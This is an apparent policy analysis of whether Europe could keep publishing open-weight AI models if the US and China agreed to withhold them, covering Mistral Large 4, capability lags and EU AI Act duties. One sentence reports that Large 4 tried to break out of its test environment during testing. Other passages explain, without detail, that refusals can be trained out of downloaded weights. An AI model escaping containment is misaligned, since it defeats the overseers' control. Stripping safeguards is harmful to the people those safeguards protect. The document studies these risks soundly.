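# Europe as a haven for open-weight AI models that a US–China agreement would withhold

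## What the United States and China might agree to withhold, and why Europe matters

American and Chinese companies train the most capable AI models, and some publish them for anyone to download. In 2026 the two governments resumed official talks about the risks of AI. Such talks could eventually lead to a withholding agreement, under which developers in both countries would stop publishing models above some level of capability. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. An agreement would bind only the two countries that signed it, so developers in Europe could go on publishing models that people everywhere, including in the United States and China, could download. How much the agreement achieved would depend partly on what Europeans could build, what their governments allowed, and how much pressure Washington and Beijing applied.

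### Open and closed models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training software adjusts these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further.

The developer of an open-weight model puts the file containing its weights online for anyone to download, and may also share the training data and code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has committed to publishing all its weights under the MIT License, which lets users do almost anything with them. With a closed model, the file stays on the servers of the developer or its licensed hosts, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

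A developer can withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 off the market after the US government restricted foreign access to it (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). DeepSeek could not withdraw a model whose weights it had already published. It could delete its own upload, but not the copies on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy could upload it again.

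Safeguards have the same weakness. The developer of a closed service can filter requests and block accounts, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the filter and train the model to stop refusing. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers have adapted open models for harmful biological and cyber uses with little computing power. Borders slow the spread of open models only a little. China blocks Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing them, yet Loke and Casper report that models from Chinese companies make up 41 percent of the site's downloads.

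### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing had tried to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegation soon turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping did affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

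Its attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public. The model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

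Bessent did not mention open weights, but taken literally, his aim rules out publishing the weights of whichever models he meant by "these models". A company can keep a closed model from criminals by checking its customers and cutting off suspicious ones, but it can't do this once anyone can download the weights. Neither government has said publicly that the aim rules out open release, though Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, expected open-source risks to be discussed in September.

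Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held that first dialogue in New York in late September. The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi agreed to such a channel at the White House a few days later. They also agreed to continue the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger for a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on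 how serious an incident must be to require notification.

An incident channel deals with incidents after they happen. Bessent came closer to the question of release in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

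Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The most concrete result on AI was an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions that use it. Bessent announced this on television the next day, but it appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. In their account of the meeting, Chinese officials promised more cooperation on AI in general terms. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal guardrails. Asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu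 Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

After three summits, the United States and China have a dialogue, a planned alert channel and an oral understanding about military use, none of which limits what a developer may release.

Both governments have promoted open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said they had "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. Washington debated open weights in July 2026, but by October it had not banned even the Chinese ones, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China has more at stake. Its developers publish almost all their models, which helps to embed Chinese technology at home and abroad and softens the effect of American chip controls. Beijing may be reconsidering, since officials there were weighing controls on model weights in July, according to *US-China AI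 rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026). Still, a withholding agreement would require each government to reverse a policy that it believes serves its own interests, at least for the strongest models.

### What an agreement could contain

Any agreement would need a release threshold, a line above which developers may not publish weights. The negotiators could draw it by capability, meaning what a model can do. DeepSeek supplied a worked example in December 2026, when it published a policy that qualifies its earlier promise to release everything. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three tiers:

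- If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against its red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval. It must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
- If it matches or beats the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can demonstrate and document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

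DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that poses no chemical risk could therefore still fail on cyberattacks. The test without guardrails matters because people who download the model will run it under the same conditions.

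This is one company's policy, and the company judges its own compliance. A treaty modelled on it would have a further problem, because the line between the lower two tiers moves with the best open-weight model in the world, whoever publishes it. If American and Chinese developers all adopted the rule and held back everything above that line, the line would stay where it was until an outsider, such as a European developer, published a stronger model. Everyone following the rule could then freely release any model weaker than that one. Negotiators could avoid this with a fixed test, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network without human help, but they would have to agree on the test and keep it up to date.

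They could also draw the line by training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, all in use for every token, and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to

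6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is just below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training it, but can learn its capabilities only afterwards. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though. A developer can train a small model on a stronger one's answers (distillation) and get much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute.

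Compute limits also look harder to negotiate. Anna Sytnik, an associate professor at St Petersburg State University, said in Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* after the Beijing summit that training thresholds were among the less realistic options. Americans might see them as a limit on their lead, and the Chinese as an attempt to preserve that lead in the name of safety. Restricting access to the most powerful models and testing their most dangerous capabilities in advance seemed more likely to her. Researchers outside government have nonetheless drafted treaties around compute limits.

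A milder agreement would allow publication after a delay. Developers would keep a new model closed for, say, a year, while others used the time to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos when it gave a group of organisations, later about 150 in 15 countries, early access so that they could strengthen their systems. Europe would then be a way round the rule only if the delay were longer than the European lag, which is the time between the first model anywhere to reach a given capability and the first European open-weight model to reach it. If the lag were eighteen months and the delay twelve, American or Chinese weights would come out before a European developer could match them, and a European release would add little.

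Finally, the two governments could require tests before release. This option is closest to what Bessent described in November, and both countries have some experience with it. A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary evaluation scheme for high-risk models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. But an agreement to test models, or to share testing methods, would withhold models only if those that failed had to stay closed, and neither government has offered to accept that.

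### Whether the two governments would agree

Loke and Casper argued for a US–China deal on open weights in The Wire China in June 2026. They say open models are an unusually good subject for agreement between governments that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, without access to the other side's laboratories. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a disaster caused by one open model could turn the public in both countries against all of them. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, then developing shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later agreeing on red lines for both open and closed models. They aim to keep open release politically viable, and a ban on releasing the strongest models would come late, if at all.

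The argument from verification is sound, and it suits a withholding agreement fairly well because nobody can publish a model in secret. But Beijing would learn that an American developer had broken the rule only after the weights were out, when neither government could take the model back.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander replied to hopes of this kind in a July Brookings commentary. They argued that each side should describe how it tests models and reduces risks, then act without making its restraint depend on the other's, rather than negotiate. They would leave policy on open-source models out of the dialogue, because China would see pressure on it as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry, and because Washington itself encourages open models. They accept that the dialogue might eventually cover restrictions on release, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

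This is advice as well as prediction, and other experts wanted agreements to go further. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, had called for agreements that would constrain Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities too. By the autumn he thought the thin results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Nothing that happened in Shenzhen gave reason to revise that view. After the summit Bessent named America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that view, the United States has reason to stay ahead of China and little need for joint restraint.

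OpenAI and Anthropic already sell closed models, and DeepSeek has now given itself grounds to withhold its best ones. If other Chinese developers also withheld theirs, the strongest models of both countries would stay closed even without a treaty. Washington and Beijing would then have a weaker case for demanding that Europeans keep their weights closed too, because there would be no agreement to undermine.

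### How Europe could become a haven

A haven here means a jurisdiction where developers can still publish models above the release threshold, both legally and in practice. Any state outside the agreement could in principle become one. Europe could do so in three ways, with very different requirements.

A European company could train its own model and publish it. This is the simplest case and the most expensive, because the company would have to reach the release threshold without the strongest American and Chinese weights, which would no longer be available to build on.

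American or Chinese developers could instead move to Europe, or give a model to a European company that publishes it under its own name. Their knowledge would make up for any lack of capability in Europe. Chinese developers already have some reason to consider Europe, since American rules of November 2026 restrict them from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, which draws on a Reuters report, names Europe as one place where they will have to seek computing power. However, renting servers is a much smaller step than moving a company. Either government could forbid the export of weights, and it would keep power over any staff, owners and assets that stayed behind.

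Europeans could also take weights that are already public, keep them available and train them further. Many Chinese laboratories did something similar when they first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the US company Meta, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. Hosting alone would only preserve models from before the agreement. To offer more than that, Europeans would have to train an old model until it passed the release threshold. The longer the agreement lasted, the further their starting point would fall behind the frontier.

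Each of these needs capability, legal permission, a motive and enough resistance to outside pressure, in different proportions.

| | Capability | Legal permission | Motive | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans train and release their own model | Chips, money and staff to reach the threshold | European law must allow the release | The developer must gain more from publishing than from selling access | Chip suppliers, investors and hosting sites may be American |
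| Foreign developers move, or release through a European company | Comes with the developer | The home country must let the weights or the know-how leave, and European law must allow the release | The developer must want openness enough to risk its position at home | The home government can act against people and assets |
| Europeans host or further train published weights | Little for hosting, more for further training | The original licence and European law must both allow it | Users want to keep models they rely on | Hosting sites and cloud providers are the weak point |

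A developer must want to publish a model, and its government must want to allow it, even when Washington and Beijing both object. A company may give way for commercial reasons even though its government approves of the release, or it may want to publish when its government has accepted the threshold as part of a wider bargain over trade or security.

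## Mistral Large 4: what Europe can build and release

Of European companies, Mistral AI, a three-year-old company in Paris, came closest in 2026 to training a model above the release threshold. It published the weights of that model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October. The model's scores and the modest cluster used to train it are the best available guide to what models Europe could publish if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

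### Three weeks from preview to weights

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October. Customers could reach it only through Mistral's servers, so the model was closed for the next three weeks. Mistral monitored requests and automatically blocked malicious ones, especially those about cyberattacks. It also set up a second, private channel for leading security firms and state authorities, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that these partners used the same model with lighter moderation and extended cyber abilities, and tried to misuse it as a real attacker would.

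During Mistral's testing, the model tried to go beyond its test environment. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told Reuters that Mistral had expected this and prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

In October, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also testing how well Mistral models find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Anthropic had only given the agency access in September to Claude Mythos, the American model that caused so much alarm in the spring. ENISA is therefore one of the few public bodies that could compare a European model with Mythos.

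On the day the preview opened, before most of this testing could have produced results, Mistral named 27 October as the publication date. It missed that date by two days. The testers evidently had a chance to improve the model and its safeguards, but Mistral seems to have treated publication itself as settled. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the version put on Hugging Face was an upgrade, and that the company attributed part of the improvement to the tests with governments and corporate users. Stock told reporters that once the model was out, "it's impossible to contain access", which he meant partly as a selling point, since nobody can cut users off.

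Mistral says the published model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company also concedes the model could make real attacks easier. The refusal rate applies only to the unmodified model.

Mistral withheld one variant of Large 4, built for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weak points. It gives this variant only to selected partners. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecom group Orange, was the first European security provider to join the programme. Orange Cyberdefense has promised access controls, activity logs and human supervision, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité*. Partners work under contract and may test only systems that they own or have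 explicit permission to attack, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* compares this approach with that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which also limit their strongest cyber models to chosen customers.

Mistral, the European company most committed to open weights, already withholds its most specialised attack model, although no treaty requires it to. The restriction is weaker than it would be at a company that publishes nothing, because a capable group could start from the public weights and train its own version for the same purpose. How close that version would come to Mistral's is unknown.

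### Size and hardware

Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). It is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts, and at each step it uses four of its 128 experts plus one that is always on. This reduces the computation, but all 1.05 trillion weights must still be held in memory.

The model's file is about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per weight, or about 525 at half a byte, with some loss of precision. Mistral planned versions in both formats for four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, according to Journal du Net. A home computer is far too small to run them, but a single large server is enough, and a hospital, a ministry or a well-funded criminal group could rent one.

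Training took much more. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres for roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*. Its previous flagship, Large 3, had 675 billion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Mistral trained it on 3,000 chips of an older type.

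The largest American sites are in a different class. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If a Grace Blackwell chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Mistral's 3,800 chips draw

3,800 × 2 kW = 7.6 megawatts,

less than a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough, because a company rarely gives a whole site to one training run, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Mistral has announced plans for 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which on the same assumption would draw 36 megawatts. It aims for a total of one gigawatt by 2030, according to Merien (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*. If it succeeds, all its data centres together will then have about as much power as that one American site had in 2026.

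### How good the model is

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, gave the preview 38 points and called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher. The best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size as the preview and got 46.

On 28 October, the day before Mistral published the weights, Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index with a harder version. Questions that are private or have hidden answers now make up 60 percent of the weighting, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The published Large 4 scores 26 on the new version, slightly above the 25 that Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists for the preview. The preview's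 score of 38 three weeks earlier was on the old version, so it can't be compared with these scores.

The extra weeks of training improved efficiency more. The preview averaged almost 25 minutes per task in the index, and the published model averages 15. The cost per task fell from $4.21 to $2.06.

The table combines the older scores from Tom's Hardware with newer ones from IT之家 and Artificial Analysis. Scores are comparable only within a column.

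| Model | Country | Weights at the end of October 2026 | Old index (v4.3.2) | New index (v5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | Closed | – | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Promised by 4 November | – | 46 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | Open | 46 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 45 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 39 | 32 (October update) |
| GPT-6 Luna | United States | Closed | 38 | – |
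| Mistral Large 4 Preview | France | Closed | 38 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | – | 26 |

GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, leads the preview by seven points on both versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap with the Chinese models does not seem to depend on which questions are used. The gap with the closed models is much larger and still growing. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 by mid-November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

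Large 4 is also expensive for its performance. On the old index, the preview cost $1.13 per task at list price, against $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, scored the same 38 points at $0.07 per task. One cause is that the preview used 200 million tokens to complete the index, while the median model used 81 million.

Mistral's own documentation puts Chinese open models ahead on the general index. Mistral says the preview beat the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark of legal tasks and beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in finance. It trailed Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in agentic software development.

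Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mistral reported 28 percent for the preview, and Artificial Analysis reported 27. For the published model Mistral reports 41 percent, a far bigger gain than the model's single point on the new index. A model needs software to pass its commands to the computer and return the results, and the choice of software may explain part of the jump. A table in RGB.ir's *Mistral Large 3* lists Large 4 at 42 percent on Terminal-Bench when it runs inside Vibe, Mistral's own coding agent. If Mistral measured its 41 percent the same way, the figure describes the model together with a tool that Mistral designed for it. The table omits the benchmark version, so it can't confirm this.

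### Cyber ability

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said at the launch that the model was "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber". This is true of one test. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. The preview scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, with MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 79. On the two other tests in Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index it did much less well:

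| | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 79% | 63% | 26% | 56 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 56% | 20% | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 82% | 51% | 16% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 63% | 37% | 33 |

Mistral correctly advertises that Large 4 is among the top five models in the world on this index, but the ranking depends on how often models refuse tasks as much as on how capable they are. The best closed models rank low because they refused some of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored zero on CyberGym but more than twice Large 4's result on DeepsecBench.

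Mistral cites closed models' refusals as a reason to use its own model. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a closed model may refuse to help. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers have little or no access to closed models, so they can't use them for defense. These arguments are fair, but they apply equally to attackers, who also want a model that completes the task and that nobody can take away.

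### The European lag

The lag for Large 4's level of ability ends on 29 October 2026, when the weights came out. The beginning is harder to date.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 clearly beats Large 4 on both versions of the index. Mistral began offering GLM-5.3 to customers in August, two to three months before Large 4's weights became available. A weaker Chinese model may have reached Large 4's level even earlier, so Large 4 is at least two months behind Chinese models.

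Closed models reached this level sooner, but the date has to be estimated because Artificial Analysis does not re-score every old model when it changes its index. Using its own capabilities index, Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index and finds a recent gap of two to three and a half months. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4.

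If GLM-5.3 was typical, a closed model had reached its level two to four months before it came out. Large 4 followed two to three months after GLM-5.3, which brings the lag to four to seven months. The actual lag is longer, because Large 4 is weaker than GLM-5.3 and a closed model would have reached Large 4's level earlier. The top score on the new index rose by seven points between late October and mid-November alone, but progress comes in jumps, so adding one to three months seems a reasonable guess. That puts the European lag at five to ten months.

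The lag is more likely to be in the upper half of the range. IT之家 reports that when Artificial Analysis moved to private questions, the gap between the best open model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Open models had apparently done better on the public questions than their general ability would predict, so lag estimates based on the older index are probably too short.

The estimate also reflects a favourable moment for Europe. Until 29 October, Mistral's best open-weight model on the new index was Medium 3.5, with 5 points. Mistral reached every level between 5 and 26 on that day, so its lag had lasted much longer at the lower levels. Above 26, the lag is still growing. A company that releases a flagship once a year will look far behind for most of that year.

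There is also little sign that Europe has caught up over the past two years. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 scored 128.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two days later scored 129.1. OpenAI had first released GPT-4o in May. If the May version was about as good, the lag was around six months then too. Artificial Analysis has since introduced a Progress Index that places models released since late 2022 on one scale. Its *AI Trends* plots the results by country, with a separate series for open weights. That series tracks the lag better than the chain of estimates used here.

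### What an agreement would do to the lag

A lag of less than a year is surprisingly short for a company with a hundredth of the power of the largest American site. One explanation is that followers can read the leaders' technical reports, test their own models against published ones, and see which methods worked before spending money on them. Chinese developers have supplied many of these reports and models.

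A withholding agreement would stop the release of new weights above the threshold. It might also stop the reports, since a detailed description of how to train a dangerous model is itself sensitive. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, so it would not lose its foundation if Chinese weights were withheld. Only its engineers know how much it gained from Chinese research. If it gained a lot, its progress would slow just as the models it was chasing became available only through their developers' servers. Mistral could still pay for access to those models, but the developers' terms generally forbid customers from training a rival on the answers.

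The agreement could also help Mistral. It would be the only source of new models for companies that need to run one on their own machines, and researchers who want to publish might prefer to work there. It is conjecture whether this would bring in enough money and staff to make up for the lost research. The benefit would certainly come more slowly than the loss, because Mistral can use a technical report the day it appears, while a data centre takes years to build.

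A European model could eventually fill the gap left by a permanent ban on release, whether it took eight months or two years. But if an agreement only delayed publication by a year, the present lag would put a European model out two to seven months before the American and Chinese weights. If the loss of Chinese research added seven months to the lag, most or all of that lead would disappear.

From the first day of a permanent agreement, any new Mistral flagship above the threshold would be the strongest new open model in the world, for lack of competition, but older Chinese models might still be stronger. Their weights would remain in circulation, and several of them already outperform Large 4. Its successor would need to score at least six points higher than Large 4 on the new index to pass GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and more than 20 points higher to pass Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot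 published that model's weights as promised. Until a Mistral model passed the available Chinese ones, users who cared about ability and price would have good reason to keep running those, and Mistral's releases would add little to what anyone could already do.

Mistral has made a jump of that size before, from 5 points with Medium 3.5 to 26 with Large 4. The next 20 points may be harder to gain, but it would be rash to assume that the company can't do it with several times as many chips.

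### Would a European model cross the threshold?

Suppose the two governments set the threshold at the most dangerous cyber ability known in November 2026. That ability may well belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company offers only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS.

Large 4 probably falls well short of this. Its best result is on a test of reproducing and repairing vulnerabilities, which is a narrower job than discovering dozens of unknown ones in a browser that professionals have examined for years. On DeepsecBench it scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Mistral says its internal tests covered malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency and writing detection rules. These skills are useful, but they don't suggest a model like GPT-6 Cyber. Under such an agreement, Mistral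 could have released Large 4 anywhere, including in the United States and China, so releasing it in Europe would not have avoided any restriction.

If the lag of five to ten months applied to cyber ability, a European open-weight model would cross this line between April and September 2027. That is probably too early, because the lag comes from general tests, while OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber for security work. Mistral would also have to choose to publish a model that strong, and the agreement could cause further delay. Late 2027 or 2028 seems more realistic, though the date could be much earlier or later.

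A stricter threshold would bring the date forward. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and five to ten months later is September 2026 to February 2027, a period that includes the release of Large 4. Large 4 does not necessarily match Mythos, whose cyber ability was unusual for its time. But if Washington and Beijing set the threshold at Mythos's level, the next European flagship, or even an improved Large 4, might already exceed it.

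Mistral's restricted variant complicates the test. A specialised version will normally reach a cyber threshold before the general model does, and Mistral could keep the specialised version closed while publishing the general one. Inspectors who tested only the published model might pass it, even though an outsider could push it past the threshold with a few weeks of further training. An effective threshold for open-weight models would have to apply to what a competent user could turn the model into.

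The German magazine t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) describes Mistral as the EU's only AI laboratory with a reputation for competing globally. Mistral's top ranking outside the United States and China implies that no other European model tested by Artificial Analysis had scored higher. Another European developer could build on Large 4's weights, but Mistral is currently the haven's only source of frontier models trained in Europe.

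## The EU AI Act: when European law allows open weights

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and directly applicable in every member state, has no licensing system for AI models, so Mistral did not need permission under it to publish Large 4. The Act does impose duties on developers, and these are much heavier for the most capable models. A developer of open weights can meet some of these duties easily, but others fit closed models better because they assume that the developer keeps some control over the model after release.

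### What every developer must do

The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and offers it on the EU market under its own name. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that they apply wherever the company is based. The rules cover general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Nobody can list all those tasks in advance, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, uses a rule of thumb. It counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce language, or turn text into images or video, and Large 4 easily qualifies.

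The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every provider four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Open-source developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative inside it, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone.

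Large 4 may not qualify for this relief. Its predecessor, Large 3, came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as Mistral AI announced. Large 4 uses the company's own variant of the MIT License, and anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence, according to News.at. The Act does not define "open source", which leaves the Commission some room for interpretation, as the law firm Orrick points out in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Still, a licence that reserves one kind of commercial use for the developer does not obviously allow "usage" in the sense of Article 53. If the Commission read Article 53 strictly, Mistral would owe the full documentation even for a harmless model, but the extra paperwork would hardly stop a release.

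### Why the relief ends at systemic risk

A model loses this relief entirely if it carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

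Openness and an open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse a systemic-risk model from the rules, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles. This makes sense because the relief for open models is from documentation duties. Documentation tells authorities and customers how a model works, and someone who has the weights and a description of the architecture can find out much of this alone, but having them does not make a dangerous model safer.

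A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk itself (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute before they start training, so the Commission could hear about a model months before its release.

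A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can argue that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities that the threshold is meant to indicate, or show that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. The threshold dates from 2023, and by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising it would free some European developers from the extra duties, though probably not any whose model was strong enough to matter to Washington and Beijing.

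A provider whose model carries systemic risk has four further duties: to evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce the systemic risks; to document and report serious incidents; and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties and confirms that an open licence does not automatically exempt providers from them.

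Open release affects each of these duties differently. Mistral can evaluate a model before publication as thoroughly as OpenAI can, but it will learn of fewer incidents because it cannot see what people do with the weights on their own machines. The duty to secure the model loses most of its purpose once the developer publishes the weights. Reducing risk is the hardest duty to meet, because most safeguards depend on the developer running the model.

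### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The Act does not spell out how much testing or protection is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill this gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. According to Arab48, the Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

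One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce risk, unless less advanced methods can conclusively rule the risk out. They also agree to evaluate the model throughout its life and keep checking whether their safeguards work (European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025).

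For a developer about to publish weights, the important commitments apply before release. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, and may put the model on the market only if the model stays within that level. It must explain this judgement to the AI Office in a report on the model. Its safeguards must also be robust enough for the way it plans to distribute the model, and the chapter lists further training among the attacks they may have to withstand.

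This last requirement is a serious problem for open weights. Even if Large 4 refuses malicious requests as shipped, the Code requires Mistral to consider the model after a hostile user has trained the refusals away, which no developer can reliably prevent. A signatory can therefore justify an open release mainly by showing that the model is not too dangerous even without safeguards, or that it adds little to what attackers can already download.

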